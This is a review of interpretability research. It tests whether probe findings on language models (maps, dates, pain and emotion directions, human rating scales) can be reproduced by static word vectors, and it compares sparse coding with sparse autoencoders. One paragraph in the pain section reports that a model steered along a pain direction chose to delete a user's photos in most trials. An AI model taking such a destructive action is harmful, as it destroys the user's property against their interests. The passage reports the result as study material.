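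To see how much of Llama-2's map overlaps with the one in static vectors, Barenholtz fitted a linear function from the static vectors to the activations and subtracted its predictions. This removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but R² on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Subtracting random directions with the same variance made almost no difference. Averaged word vectors therefore also contain, in some form, most of the information the probe uses in Llama-2.

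### Names with more than one owner

A static vector for *Washington* mixes a president, a state, a capital city and many smaller towns, whereas a transformer can often use the rest of the name to distinguish them. To estimate how much this helps, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns one fixed vector for each word and each Wikipedia article, so the articles on George Washington and Washington state have different vectors.

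These entity vectors exist for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the figures. The results below cover only the test items that have one.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude R² | Median error | Year of death R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
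| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

One fixed vector per entity gets about the same R² as Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates. But Pythia's median error on places is 1,192 km, half that of the entity vectors. R² uses squared errors, so the largest errors count most. Pythia must therefore get most places fairly close and a few badly wrong, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong nearly everywhere. The median is probably the better measure of whether a model has a usable map.

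The entity vectors also have two unfair advantages. Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place or person, which a transformer has to infer from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place data. He presents them as an existence proof, not a fair competitor. They show that fixed word associations can produce scores this high once an ambiguous name like "Washington" has been matched to the right person or place.

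### Countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country membership was well founded. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor that assigns each place the average position of places in its true country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores.

For year of death, a predictor given only the century would score 1.00 after rounding. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, compared with roughly 450 for the death years in the whole dataset. The century therefore leaves 29² / 450², or 0.4 percent, of the variance unexplained.

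A high R² on these datasets therefore mostly reflects sorting into the right country or century. The predictions are poor within those groups. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no model got above 0.12. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, its R² on latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

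But because the country alone gives 0.96, even a model with a flawless map of every province could gain only another 0.04, and a probe fitted to the whole world has little to gain from local detail. Barenholtz's follow-up suggests that the world probe misses some of that detail. He subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also subtracted what the averaged word vectors add beyond the country label, they fell to 0.46 and 0.39.

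So Llama-2 contains some local geography, most of which a linear map can't find in averaged word vectors. Some of the difference may be information about which town a name refers to, since entity vectors also order places within countries better than averaged word vectors do.

On Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset, a probe trained only on US places reached 0.80 in Llama-2-7B, which is a good score within a single country. Information about the state might account for much of this score, just as information about the country does for the world dataset. Barenholtz ran the static baseline on only two of the six datasets, and this was not one of them, so there is no static score for comparison.

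The largest transformer Barenholtz tested, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, which also limits his comparison. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters removed about a quarter of the remaining squared error in Gurnee and Tegmark's results, and Barenholtz notes that bigger models may contain more than coarse sorting.

### Leaving out whole continents

A random split tests a probe on new places in familiar countries. Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. In that test, every representation did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error was over 140 degrees for both the word vectors and the transformers.

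The longitude result is weaker evidence against a map than it looks. Imagine a model with a perfect globe inside it, storing each place as a point on a sphere. Longitude is an angle around the axis, and no weighted sum of the three coordinates equals that angle. A linear probe could fit it tolerably over Europe, Africa and Asia and would still go badly wrong in the Americas. (The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, had complained from the other side that Gurnee and Tegmark's longitude runs from −180 to 180 without joining up.)

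That explanation does not apply to latitude, which depends only on height along the globe's axis. Over most inhabited latitudes the relation is close to a straight line, so a probe trained on the other four continents should get Europe about right. For Llama-2, however, the median error was 34 degrees, roughly the difference in latitude between Paris and Dakar. This fits the theory that a probe adds up slow waves to approximate a straight line, because such a sum need not stay straight outside the range of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier, since holding out one country leaves its neighbours in the training set.

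Barenholtz ran a similar test on dates, dividing the figures into five periods and leaving out one at a time. The language models kept a small advantage: Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, ran into the same difficulty with a different method. Using vectors from commercial embedding models, they built a concept direction from a few early texts and a few late ones, then ranked other texts along it. The method put US presidents' State of the Union speeches in nearly the right order. It also worked for daily news dated between the early and late examples, but not reliably for dates outside that range. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the direction follows changes in what the texts are about rather than a universal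 axis of time. They had no static baseline, and averaged word vectors should also pick up slow changes in subject matter.

### A pain direction

Barenholtz applied the same approach to two claims about inner states. The first is from *The Pain Axis*, in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences about painful situations, such as injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. Another 100 control sentences covered fear, anger and disgust, bad news about the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction is the usual difference of averages, pain minus controls, after removing the main ways in which the control sentences differ from one another.

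They scored the direction by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies farther along the direction than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose three pain sentences have positions 5, 4 and 2, and two controls have positions 3 and 1. The pain sentence is farther along in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

| Method | Natural sentences | Sentences from a fixed template |
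|---|---|---|
| Best keyword-style baseline | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Averaged static vectors | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

All scores are for sentences left out when computing the direction. Static vectors score about halfway between surface features and the language models. Tagliabue and colleagues later ran the check themselves, crediting Barenholtz with the idea, and got 0.84 to 0.88 on the natural sentences. Static vectors do much worse at separating pain from a different set of sentences, about intense *positive* experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. The language models separated the two in every case, though Tagliabue and colleagues gave no figures.

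The baseline also helps test whether the direction is about pain or about unpleasantness in general. In the language models its cosine with a fear direction was only 0.12, but this is not good evidence that the two are distinct, because the low value comes from how the direction was built. The controls include the fear sentences, so subtracting the controls removes much of what pain shares with fear. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same jump in static vectors, from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61. Any vectors that reflect the vocabulary of the sentences will give a low cosine when the fear sentences are among the controls.

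Static vectors did not reproduce other properties of the direction. Tagliabue and colleagues projected 420 short conversations onto it. In some, a user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model, and in others, the user described their own grief, illness or abuse. The first group scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than the second in the language models. In four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30, because both kinds of conversation contain many words about suffering.

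The two groups also differ in content, so Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote some of the insults to target the speaker, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the category, and the rewritten items scored only about half as far above neutral conversations as the originals. An average of word vectors barely changes when *you're* becomes *I'm*, so the language models are clearly combining words in a way that the baseline cannot. However, Tagliabue and colleagues read the activation just before the model's reply, so the direction might track the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own.

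They also steered a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model with the direction and let it choose between two buttons. When one button deleted the user's photos and the other did nothing, the model chose deletion in 75 percent of trials, compared with 13 percent for random directions and none without steering. But it pressed a "relieves your pain" button that carried no penalty less often than the unsteered model did. Static vectors produce no behaviour, so these results can't be compared with the baseline.

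### Emotion without the emotion word

The second claim concerns directions for emotion concepts, which Sofroniew and colleagues reported in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026. They computed the directions from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. To capture the concept and not the word, they told the story writer never to use the emotion's name or a synonym. They also steered the model with these directions.

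The ban removes one word but leaves the words that usually surround it. In one of their stories for *desperate*, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and his wife has left him. A static vector for *desperate* reflects the words that usually appear near it, including words about arrest, unemployment and abandonment. Averaging the vectors of the story's words therefore gives a vector close to *desperate*, although the word never appears. LSA matched *human* with *user* in the same way.

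Barenholtz tested this with stories about twelve emotions, holding out some of the topics. The original stories are not public, so he used a replication set that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. His results therefore test the procedure rather than Claude on its own material. Directions built from averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8 percent by chance. When he used only the static vector of the emotion's name, without the training stories, the AUC was still 0.75 to 0.80.

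Stories written to obey a ban may contain more hints than usual, so he repeated the test on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion word or a closely related word, and removing them lowered the average by only about 0.01.

Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' scenarios provide a better control than the ban, because they change a single quantity while keeping the wording nearly the same. Averaged word vectors barely differ between such scenarios. Barenholtz names these scenarios and the steering as the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

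### What the baseline refutes

Static vectors contain only word statistics, yet linear probes on them recover coordinates and dates with considerable accuracy, including for names outside the probe's training set. Even highly accurate decoding is therefore not sufficient evidence of a world model. The same applies to pain and emotion, because vocabulary alone can largely separate two sets of sentences written to use different words.

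Barenholtz says his results do not show that language models lack world models, and the question remains open. A transformer could start from the same word associations and build something more structured. Llama-2's lower median error and its ordering of places within countries are consistent with that, but also with a richer version of the same associations. The baseline cannot distinguish these two explanations, partly because it is so simple. It averages word vectors, so it ignores word order and probably understates what word statistics could supply.

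Static vectors require little compute to use as a control, and other researchers have started to use them. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares the similarity structure of language models with that of word2vec and GloVe, and finds that the agreement differs markedly between groups of concepts. A baseline score from one set of items may therefore be weak evidence about another set.

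Barenholtz suggests tests in which the property conflicts with the words, such as a text that puts a place somewhere its name and the words that usually appear near it would not suggest. Davis had proposed something similar in 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis suggested asking the model how far one of those cities is from a city that the probe places correctly, and checking whether the answer matches the misplaced position. He bet "very long odds" that it would not.

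## Human data: feature norms, rating scales and model geometry

Researchers can check a probe for latitude against an atlas, but for most other aspects of meaning, such as whether turtles are slow or whether *winter* is closer to *cruel* than to *kind*, they need human judgments. Psychologists collect these mainly through feature norms, in which people list the properties of a concept, and rating scales, in which people place a word between two opposites. Researchers first compared both kinds of data with static word vectors, and later with language models.

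### Listing the properties of a turtle

The most widely used feature norms cover 541 concrete things, such as *dog* and *chair*. Ken McRae and colleagues published them in 2005, using properties listed by about 725 people. They kept a property for a word only if at least 5 of the 30 people who saw that word listed the property.

Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, ran a similar study online with 123 British volunteers. Each volunteer saw a word, chose an opening such as *is*, *has* or *does* from a menu, and typed in at least five properties. Thirty people saw each word. The first release has 638 concepts and includes every property that at least two people listed. These are some of the answers for *turtle*, after software had merged different wordings but before the researchers edited the list by hand:

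| Property | Times listed |
|---|---|
| has a shell | 23 |
| swims | 18 |
| is a reptile | 10 |
| lays eggs | 9 |
| is green | 8 |
| is slow | 7 |
| has four legs | 5 |
| has a tail | 4 |
| has a head | 2 |

Presumably all thirty people knew that turtles have heads, but norms record what comes to mind, so a missing property is weak evidence that a concept lacks it. McRae's cutoff of five would remove the tail as well as the head. Across the 415 concepts that the two sets of norms share, the number of properties per concept has a correlation of only 0.35, even with the same cutoff.

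Devereux and colleagues even used distributional semantics in producing the norms. They ran LSA on the table of answers, treating properties as words and concepts as documents, to find properties that meant the same thing, such as *is absorbent* and *does absorb*.

### What static vectors miss

Dana Rubinstein and colleagues (2015) found that static vectors predict taxonomic properties, such as being animate, better than attributes such as colour and size. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, tested a similar contrast on the CSLB norms. For each of 775 properties, all shared by at least five concepts, they trained a linear probe to predict which concepts have the property.

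They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten concepts have whiskers, and the probe labels eight concepts as having them, six correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Accuracy would be misleading because a probe that always output "no" would be right for nearly every concept.

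Lucy and Gauthier then compared the median F1 of perceptual properties (sight, sound, touch, taste and smell) with that of taxonomic and functional ones:

| Vectors | Words of training text | Perceptual deficit in F1, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 840 billion | 7.7 to 24.0 points |
| word2vec, news | 100 billion | 7.1 to 20.6 points |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 6 billion | −1.3 to 15.7 points |

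The deficit is clear for two of the three sets of vectors. For the third, which was built from by far the least text, functional properties also scored badly. Lucy and Gauthier formed their hypothesis on the McRae norms before testing it on the CSLB norms, which is good practice, although the two sets share most of their concepts.

Individual properties vary a lot around these averages. Among visual properties, *has whiskers* and *has a shell* scored above 50 percent, while *is triangular* and *is curved* scored below. A likely reason is that whiskers and shells are typical of particular kinds of animal, so a probe that can recognise the kind needs little else to predict the property. Triangular things have little else in common. If so, probes often succeed on perceptual properties by recognising taxonomic categories.

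Lucy and Gauthier left encyclopedic properties out of the main comparison because the category mixed facts such as *is found on farms* with simple attributes such as *is fresh*. Its median was well below every other category's in all three sets of vectors. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that vectors capture encyclopedic properties *better* than perceptual ones. The evidence that vectors capture perceptual properties poorly is therefore narrower than some later summaries suggest.

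GloVe and word2vec tended to fail on the same properties. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83, even though they use different algorithms and were trained on very different text. Lucy and Gauthier suggest that the norms may be incomplete for those properties, or that word statistics may lack the information. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the turtle's head example shows that the norms do have gaps.

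Ratings avoid the problem of unmentioned properties because every respondent has to answer every question. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) compared static vectors with ratings of how much various attributes matter to a concept. The vectors predicted social and cognitive attributes quite accurately, emotional ones less accurately, and perceptual, sensorimotor and spatiotemporal ones least accurately. But these ratings measure only an attribute's importance, not its value, so they can record that colour matters for *banana* but not that bananas are yellow.

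### Language models fill in the questionnaires

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four language models the same rating instructions that people had received. The human ratings covered about 4,442 words and came from two earlier surveys, with 829 and 3,500 respondents. Six of the 18 dimensions measure how strongly people experience a thing through particular senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern actions with particular body parts. The other seven, which include how good, how exciting and how easy to picture a thing is, do not directly concern a sense or a movement.

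The models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with the average human ratings on most of the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions. Agreement was significantly weaker on the eleven sensorimotor dimensions. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agrees with an individual person as closely as another person does. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

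| Type of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The test is fairly easy to pass because individuals have quirks, so a model that gives typical answers can agree with a person better than another person does. Even so, the three other models passed it on none of the eleven sensory and motor dimensions. GPT-4 passed it on six, so the study's title overstates the contrast for the best model tested.

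GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to vision. How closely a dimension relates to vision accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions, compared with 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM. Training on images probably helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues treat the analysis as a pilot.

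The order of difficulty resembles the one for static vectors in 2018, with sensory and bodily properties among the hardest. But the 2018 study probed the vectors for the information they contain, while the later study prompted models for ratings, and a model may contain information that it does not use in its answers. The later results are also limited to four models from 2022 or 2023.

### Rating a concept and describing it

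In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on both kinds of task. In the first experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, following the instructions given to people in an earlier study. Another language model sorted the answers into sensorimotor, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal associations. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues then checked whether the nouns that drew many answers in that category from people also drew many from each tested model.

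| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 235 other abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The human ceiling is the correlation expected between two separate groups of people. On the 93 words shared by the first and third tasks, the models reached 78 percent of this ceiling when rating and 32 percent when listing.

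Translation may explain some of the low agreement on listing, because the first set of human answers came from German speakers and the models saw English translations. It is not the main cause, since a second set with a different design gave almost the same result. Sorting the answers also takes judgment, and two human coders agreed on only 69 percent of them, but replacing the automatic coder with people barely changed the correlations.

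The models listed too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. This is surprising because emotional dimensions were among the easiest for the models in the study by Xu and colleagues. A model can rate how exciting a word is but omit excitement when asked to list what the word brings to mind. Larger models gave more human-like ratings but not more human-like lists.

Chlapanis and colleagues searched for SAE features that track human ratings in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They had another language model write ten sentences ending in each of 425 nouns, cut each sentence off just before the noun, and recorded which features were active at that point. This gave them candidate features for each kind of content. They then prompted the Gemma models to list properties of the 751 rated nouns and compared each candidate's activation with the human ratings.

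For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with the ratings. Choosing the best of many features inflates the correlation, but not enough to explain values this high. With 751 nouns, unrelated features would typically have correlations around 0.04, and the largest of several thousand would rarely exceed 0.2. For some dimensions, including sensory ones, the best feature correlated more strongly with human ratings than the model's own answers did. So a low score on a questionnaire does not show that the model lacks the information.

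It is less clear what the features represent. Concrete nouns tend to get high ratings for colour, touch and shape all at once, so a feature that only separated concrete from abstract nouns would track all three. Chlapanis and colleagues note that their features also respond to words outside the intended category, and they call the analysis exploratory. They compared the features with people and with the models' answers, but not with static vectors. A linear probe on GloVe for the same nouns would show how much of the 0.6 to 0.8 could come from word statistics.

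### Osgood's three factors

In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on many scales between opposites, such as *soft–hard* and *fast–slow*, a method they called the semantic differential. The ratings were highly redundant. For instance, people tend to rate the things they call soft as kind too.

Because of this redundancy, a few dimensions can replace many scales. If two scales have a correlation of 0.6, a single combined dimension accounts for (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80 percent, of their joint variance. Osgood and colleagues repeatedly found that three dimensions could summarise dozens of scales with little loss: *evaluation* (good or bad), *potency* (strong or weak) and *activity* (active or passive). Later surveys found the same three in many countries.

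In 1958, James Jenkins and colleagues published an atlas of 360 words rated on 20 such scales. Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston recently repeated the survey with 1,750 Americans and added scales on social attributes, such as *equal–unequal*. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. Both studies of language models described below use these new ratings.

### From a rating scale to a direction

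A researcher can build the same kind of scale from vectors by subtracting the vector for one antonym from that for the other. A single pair is noisy, because *kind* and *cruel* differ in more than kindness. The usual remedy is to average over several pairs and then compare each word with the result:

d = average of (positive antonym − negative antonym)

score(w) = cos(w, d)

Austin Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and James Evans used this method on static word vectors in 2019 to study cultural dimensions such as class and gender. In 2022, Gabriel Grand and colleagues applied it to the properties of objects, for example by ordering animals along a line from *small* to *large*.

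The pairing looks like an improvement on the good–bad seed words that Turney and Littman used with LSA in 2003, but with a plain average it makes no difference. For two pairs,

½[(*good* − *bad*) + (*great* − *terrible*)] = ½(*good* + *great*) − ½(*bad* + *terrible*)

Averaging the differences between paired positive and negative word vectors gives the same result as taking the difference between the average positive vector and the average negative one. How the words are paired therefore matters only if the researcher first scales each difference to the same length, which stops one pair of distant antonyms from dominating. The work of 2019 and 2022 therefore extended an existing method from good and bad to many other scales.

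### The lookup table and the middle layers

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the method to Google's Gemma 3 models, using ten antonym pairs per scale. They took the vectors from the embedding matrix, the table where a model looks up each token's vector before the first layer. These are static word vectors, although a language model learned them.

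Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, instead used activations from the middle layers of two Llama 3 models: layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter version and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter version. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations.

| | Kozlowski and colleagues | Kozlowski and Boutyline |
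|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Embedding matrix | Middle-layer activations |
| Words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| Correlation with human ratings, by scale | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to over 0.8 |
| Variance of word scores in three components | 40 to 55% | over 70% |
| Same figure for unrelated scales | 11% | 9% |

The middle layers match the human data somewhat better than the lookup table does, but most of the agreement is already present in the table. This comparison is rough because the models, words and scales differ. Agreement in the middle layers was slightly higher in the small Llama model than in the large one, so extra capacity did not improve it.

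A few strong components do not establish a human-like structure. If the word vectors vary mostly along a handful of directions for any reason, scores on every scale will depend on those directions, and three components will account for much of the variance. A more informative test is whether the *same* scales correlate in people and in models. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlations between scales across the 301 words closely followed those in the survey (r = 0.82). The cosines between the scales' directions, which do not depend on the choice of rated words, also followed the survey correlations (r = 0.76).

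The match with Osgood's factors is partial, and evaluation carries over to language models much more clearly than potency or activity. In the Gemma models, the first component is clearly evaluation and the third is roughly activity. The second contrasts *plain* and *slow* with *spicy* and *fiery*, and Kozlowski and colleagues describe it as "vibrancy" rather than potency. In the middle layers of Llama, too, only the first component matched its human counterpart well. Kozlowski and Boutyline found a much closer match when they rotated both sets of three components to the best fit. This is evidence of a shared three-dimensional space, but with only 32 scales, some of the improvement comes from the fitting itself.

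The results also bear on whether a model should keep separate concepts at right angles. Whitening, which Park and colleagues used to obtain right angles, lowered the Gemma vectors' agreement with human ratings by about 20 percent. People associate *beautiful* with *kind*, even though a thing can be one without the other, and whitening removes part of that association along with the overlap between their vectors. The overlap is therefore useful, at least for predicting human ratings.

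### Steering one scale shifts the others

If two directions overlap, moving a word along one must also move it along the other. Let d₁ and d₂ have length 1, and add α times d₁ to the word's vector w. Its position along d₂ becomes

(w + αd₁) · d₂ = w · d₂ + α cos(d₁, d₂)

If the directions for *beautiful* and *kind* have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word's vector 10 units towards *beautiful* also moves it 3 units towards *kind*. This follows from geometry alone and holds for any vectors, including LSA's. It does not show that the model's output will describe the word as kind, because many layers of computation lie between the vector and the output.

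Both studies tested this by asking the models questions such as whether they associate *winter* more with *kind* or *cruel*. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the word's vector in the embedding matrix along one scale, by 35 percent of the vector's length, and recorded how the answers changed on the other scales. These changes were proportional to the cosine between the shifted scale and the one being measured. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of scales. The larger Gemma models showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

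Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the experiment in the middle layers, changing the activations only at the tokens of the word and not at the position where the model gives its answer. The steering therefore had to work through the model's representation of *winter* rather than directly raise the probability of *kind* as the next word. Side effects again followed the cosines.

Steering had roughly a tenth of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter model that it had in the 3-billion one. The intended effects shrank as well as the side effects, so Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the drop to the large model being harder to steer in general, rather than to its scales being more separate. The scales may also be somewhat more separate, since three components accounted for over 45 percent of the variance among the scale directions in the small model, but only a little over 33 percent in the large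 one.

The method for building the scales is old, and the three-factor structure in human ratings is even older. Overlap between such directions was also familiar from static word vectors. In 2023, Boutyline and colleagues used the changing angle between gender and intelligence in these vectors to trace stereotypes over several decades. The new findings are that this geometry persists in the middle layers, where researchers usually monitor and steer models, and that it predicts the side effects of steering on a model's answers. The second finding is useful in practice because researchers can compute the cosines before they steer a model.

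### Human-like concepts or shared text

A model may agree with human ratings because it has concepts like ours, or because it learned patterns of word co-occurrence shaped by the associations of the people who wrote the text. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes a strong version of the second view, held by Joanna Bryson and Max Louwerse, who also worked on the city maps. They argue that people's use of language reflects what they have perceived, so co-occurrence already contains much of what the senses would supply. The usual objection is that text leaves out what is too obvious to mention, such as the fact that a turtle has a head.

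The two explanations make similar predictions for most ratings, but the evidence so far fits the shared-text explanation better. Static vectors also reproduce human scales, although they are derived from word counts and have no human experiences. Agreement is weakest for the senses and the body, which writing probably records least well. Models that rate words much as people do still describe them differently. In the listing tasks, models from different companies agreed with one another far more than with people, as expected if they learned from similar text. Chlapanis and colleagues note that similar training after the initial text-prediction stage may also contribute.

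Human ratings reflect more than perception. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision understand colour concepts much as sighted people do, so people evidently learn part of what they know about colour from language. A perfect match with human colour ratings would therefore not show that a model had acquired anything like sight.

The structure is real even if it has a shared source in text. A model that learned good and bad from word patterns still has a direction for them, and the steering results show that its answers depend on that direction. But if text is the source, the structure should change with the text. We can test this because the modern survey includes the same 360 words and 20 scales as the 1958 atlas. A model trained only on text from the 1950s should match the old ratings better than the new ones wherever the two differ.

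## Comparing algorithms: sparse word vectors, topic models and sparse autoencoders

To build a rating scale or train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its directions without labels, and researchers then work out what each one means. Between 2010 and 2018, several groups did the same with static word vectors, using nearly the same objective and, in one case, a sparse autoencoder.

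### The shared objective

A single coordinate of a word vector usually means nothing. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took the coordinates where the GloVe vector for *internet* has its most extreme values and listed the words with the most extreme values on each. For one coordinate, the words were *thousands*, *residents*, *palestinian* and *police*. Training depends on the dot products between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together, so little in training aligns any one coordinate with a meaning.

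Sparse coding replaces the coordinates with a longer list of directions, of which each vector uses only a few. Neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. It minimises, over all the vectors x,

Σ ( ‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ )

- x is the original vector, for a word or for a token in its context.
- D is the dictionary, a list of directions that all the vectors share.
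- a is the code for x. It has one number per direction, the strength with which x uses that direction, and most of these numbers are zero.
- Da is the reconstruction, the sum of the directions weighted by their strengths, so ‖x − Da‖² is the squared reconstruction error.
- ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, ignoring signs. This is the sparsity penalty.
- λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller penalty.

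For example, take x = (1, 1) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions, each at strength 1, reconstruct x exactly, and so does the third alone at strength 1.41. The penalty is 2λ for the first two together and 1.41λ for the third, so the method uses the third.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied this objective to word vectors, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to activations. Both had to limit the length of the directions, because otherwise doubling every length and halving every strength would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Faruqui and colleagues added a small penalty on long directions, while Cunningham and colleagues fixed every length at 1.

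The two methods differ more in how they find the codes. Faruqui and colleagues adjusted each word's code separately, in many small steps. An SAE computes the code in a single step:

a = ReLU(Mx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training fits the matrix M and the constants b together with the dictionary. This encoder is less exact but fast enough for billions of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic methods before settling on SAEs, partly for their speed. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the language model could not extract from its own activations. An SAE reduces this risk because its encoder resembles a layer of the model.

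Bricken and colleagues are clear that the decomposition is not new and call it "just a linear matrix factorization".

### Sparse codes for words

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the search for interpretable directions in word statistics back to 1989, when Ritter and Kohonen compressed a table of co-occurrence counts with SVD and arranged the results on a map. In 2010, Honkela and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. Some of the components they found matched labels in the Brown corpus, a hand-annotated collection of American English.

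In 2012, Murphy and colleagues factored a PMI table into sparse, non-negative codes. Subramanian and colleagues later justified sparsity and non-negativity by how people answer feature-norm surveys. For example, someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges but not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty.

Murphy and colleagues also used word intrusion, a test from work on topic models, to check whether people could make sense of the dimensions. A judge sees several words that rank at the top of one dimension, plus one that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. This is easy if the dimension has a clear meaning. In one puzzle that Faruqui and colleagues used, the words were *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, and the intruder was *identity*. Klindt and colleagues report that precision on this test rose from 46 percent for SVD with 300 dimensions to 92 percent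 for the sparse codes.

Faruqui and colleagues found a smaller gain when they started from existing word vectors. Their three judges averaged 57 percent on the original vectors and 71 percent on the sparse ones, where guessing would score 20 percent on average. If each of the 100 puzzles per condition counts as one observation, the difference is only about twice its standard error. The puzzles also came from the dimensions with the highest variance, so we learn little about the rest. The sparse vectors were not very sparse. For GloVe, 91 percent of the 3,000 values were zero, which leaves about 270 nonzero values, compared with 300 values in the original vectors.

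*SPINE* uses a sparse autoencoder in the modern sense, with an encoder, a decoder and 1,000 hidden units for 300-dimensional GloVe or word2vec vectors. It differs from later SAEs mainly in its penalty. Each unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and the loss penalizes a unit if its average activation across the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit could stay under that limit while being weakly active for every word, so a second penalty, Z(1 − Z) for each activation Z, discourages this by pushing activations toward 0 or 1. For example, a unit with activation 0.5 on each of four words incurs a total second penalty of 1, while a unit with activation 1 on two of the words and 0 on the other two has the same average and incurs none. Subramanian and colleagues also tried the simpler penalty λ‖a‖₁, but to get equally coherent features they had to set λ so high that reconstruction got worse.

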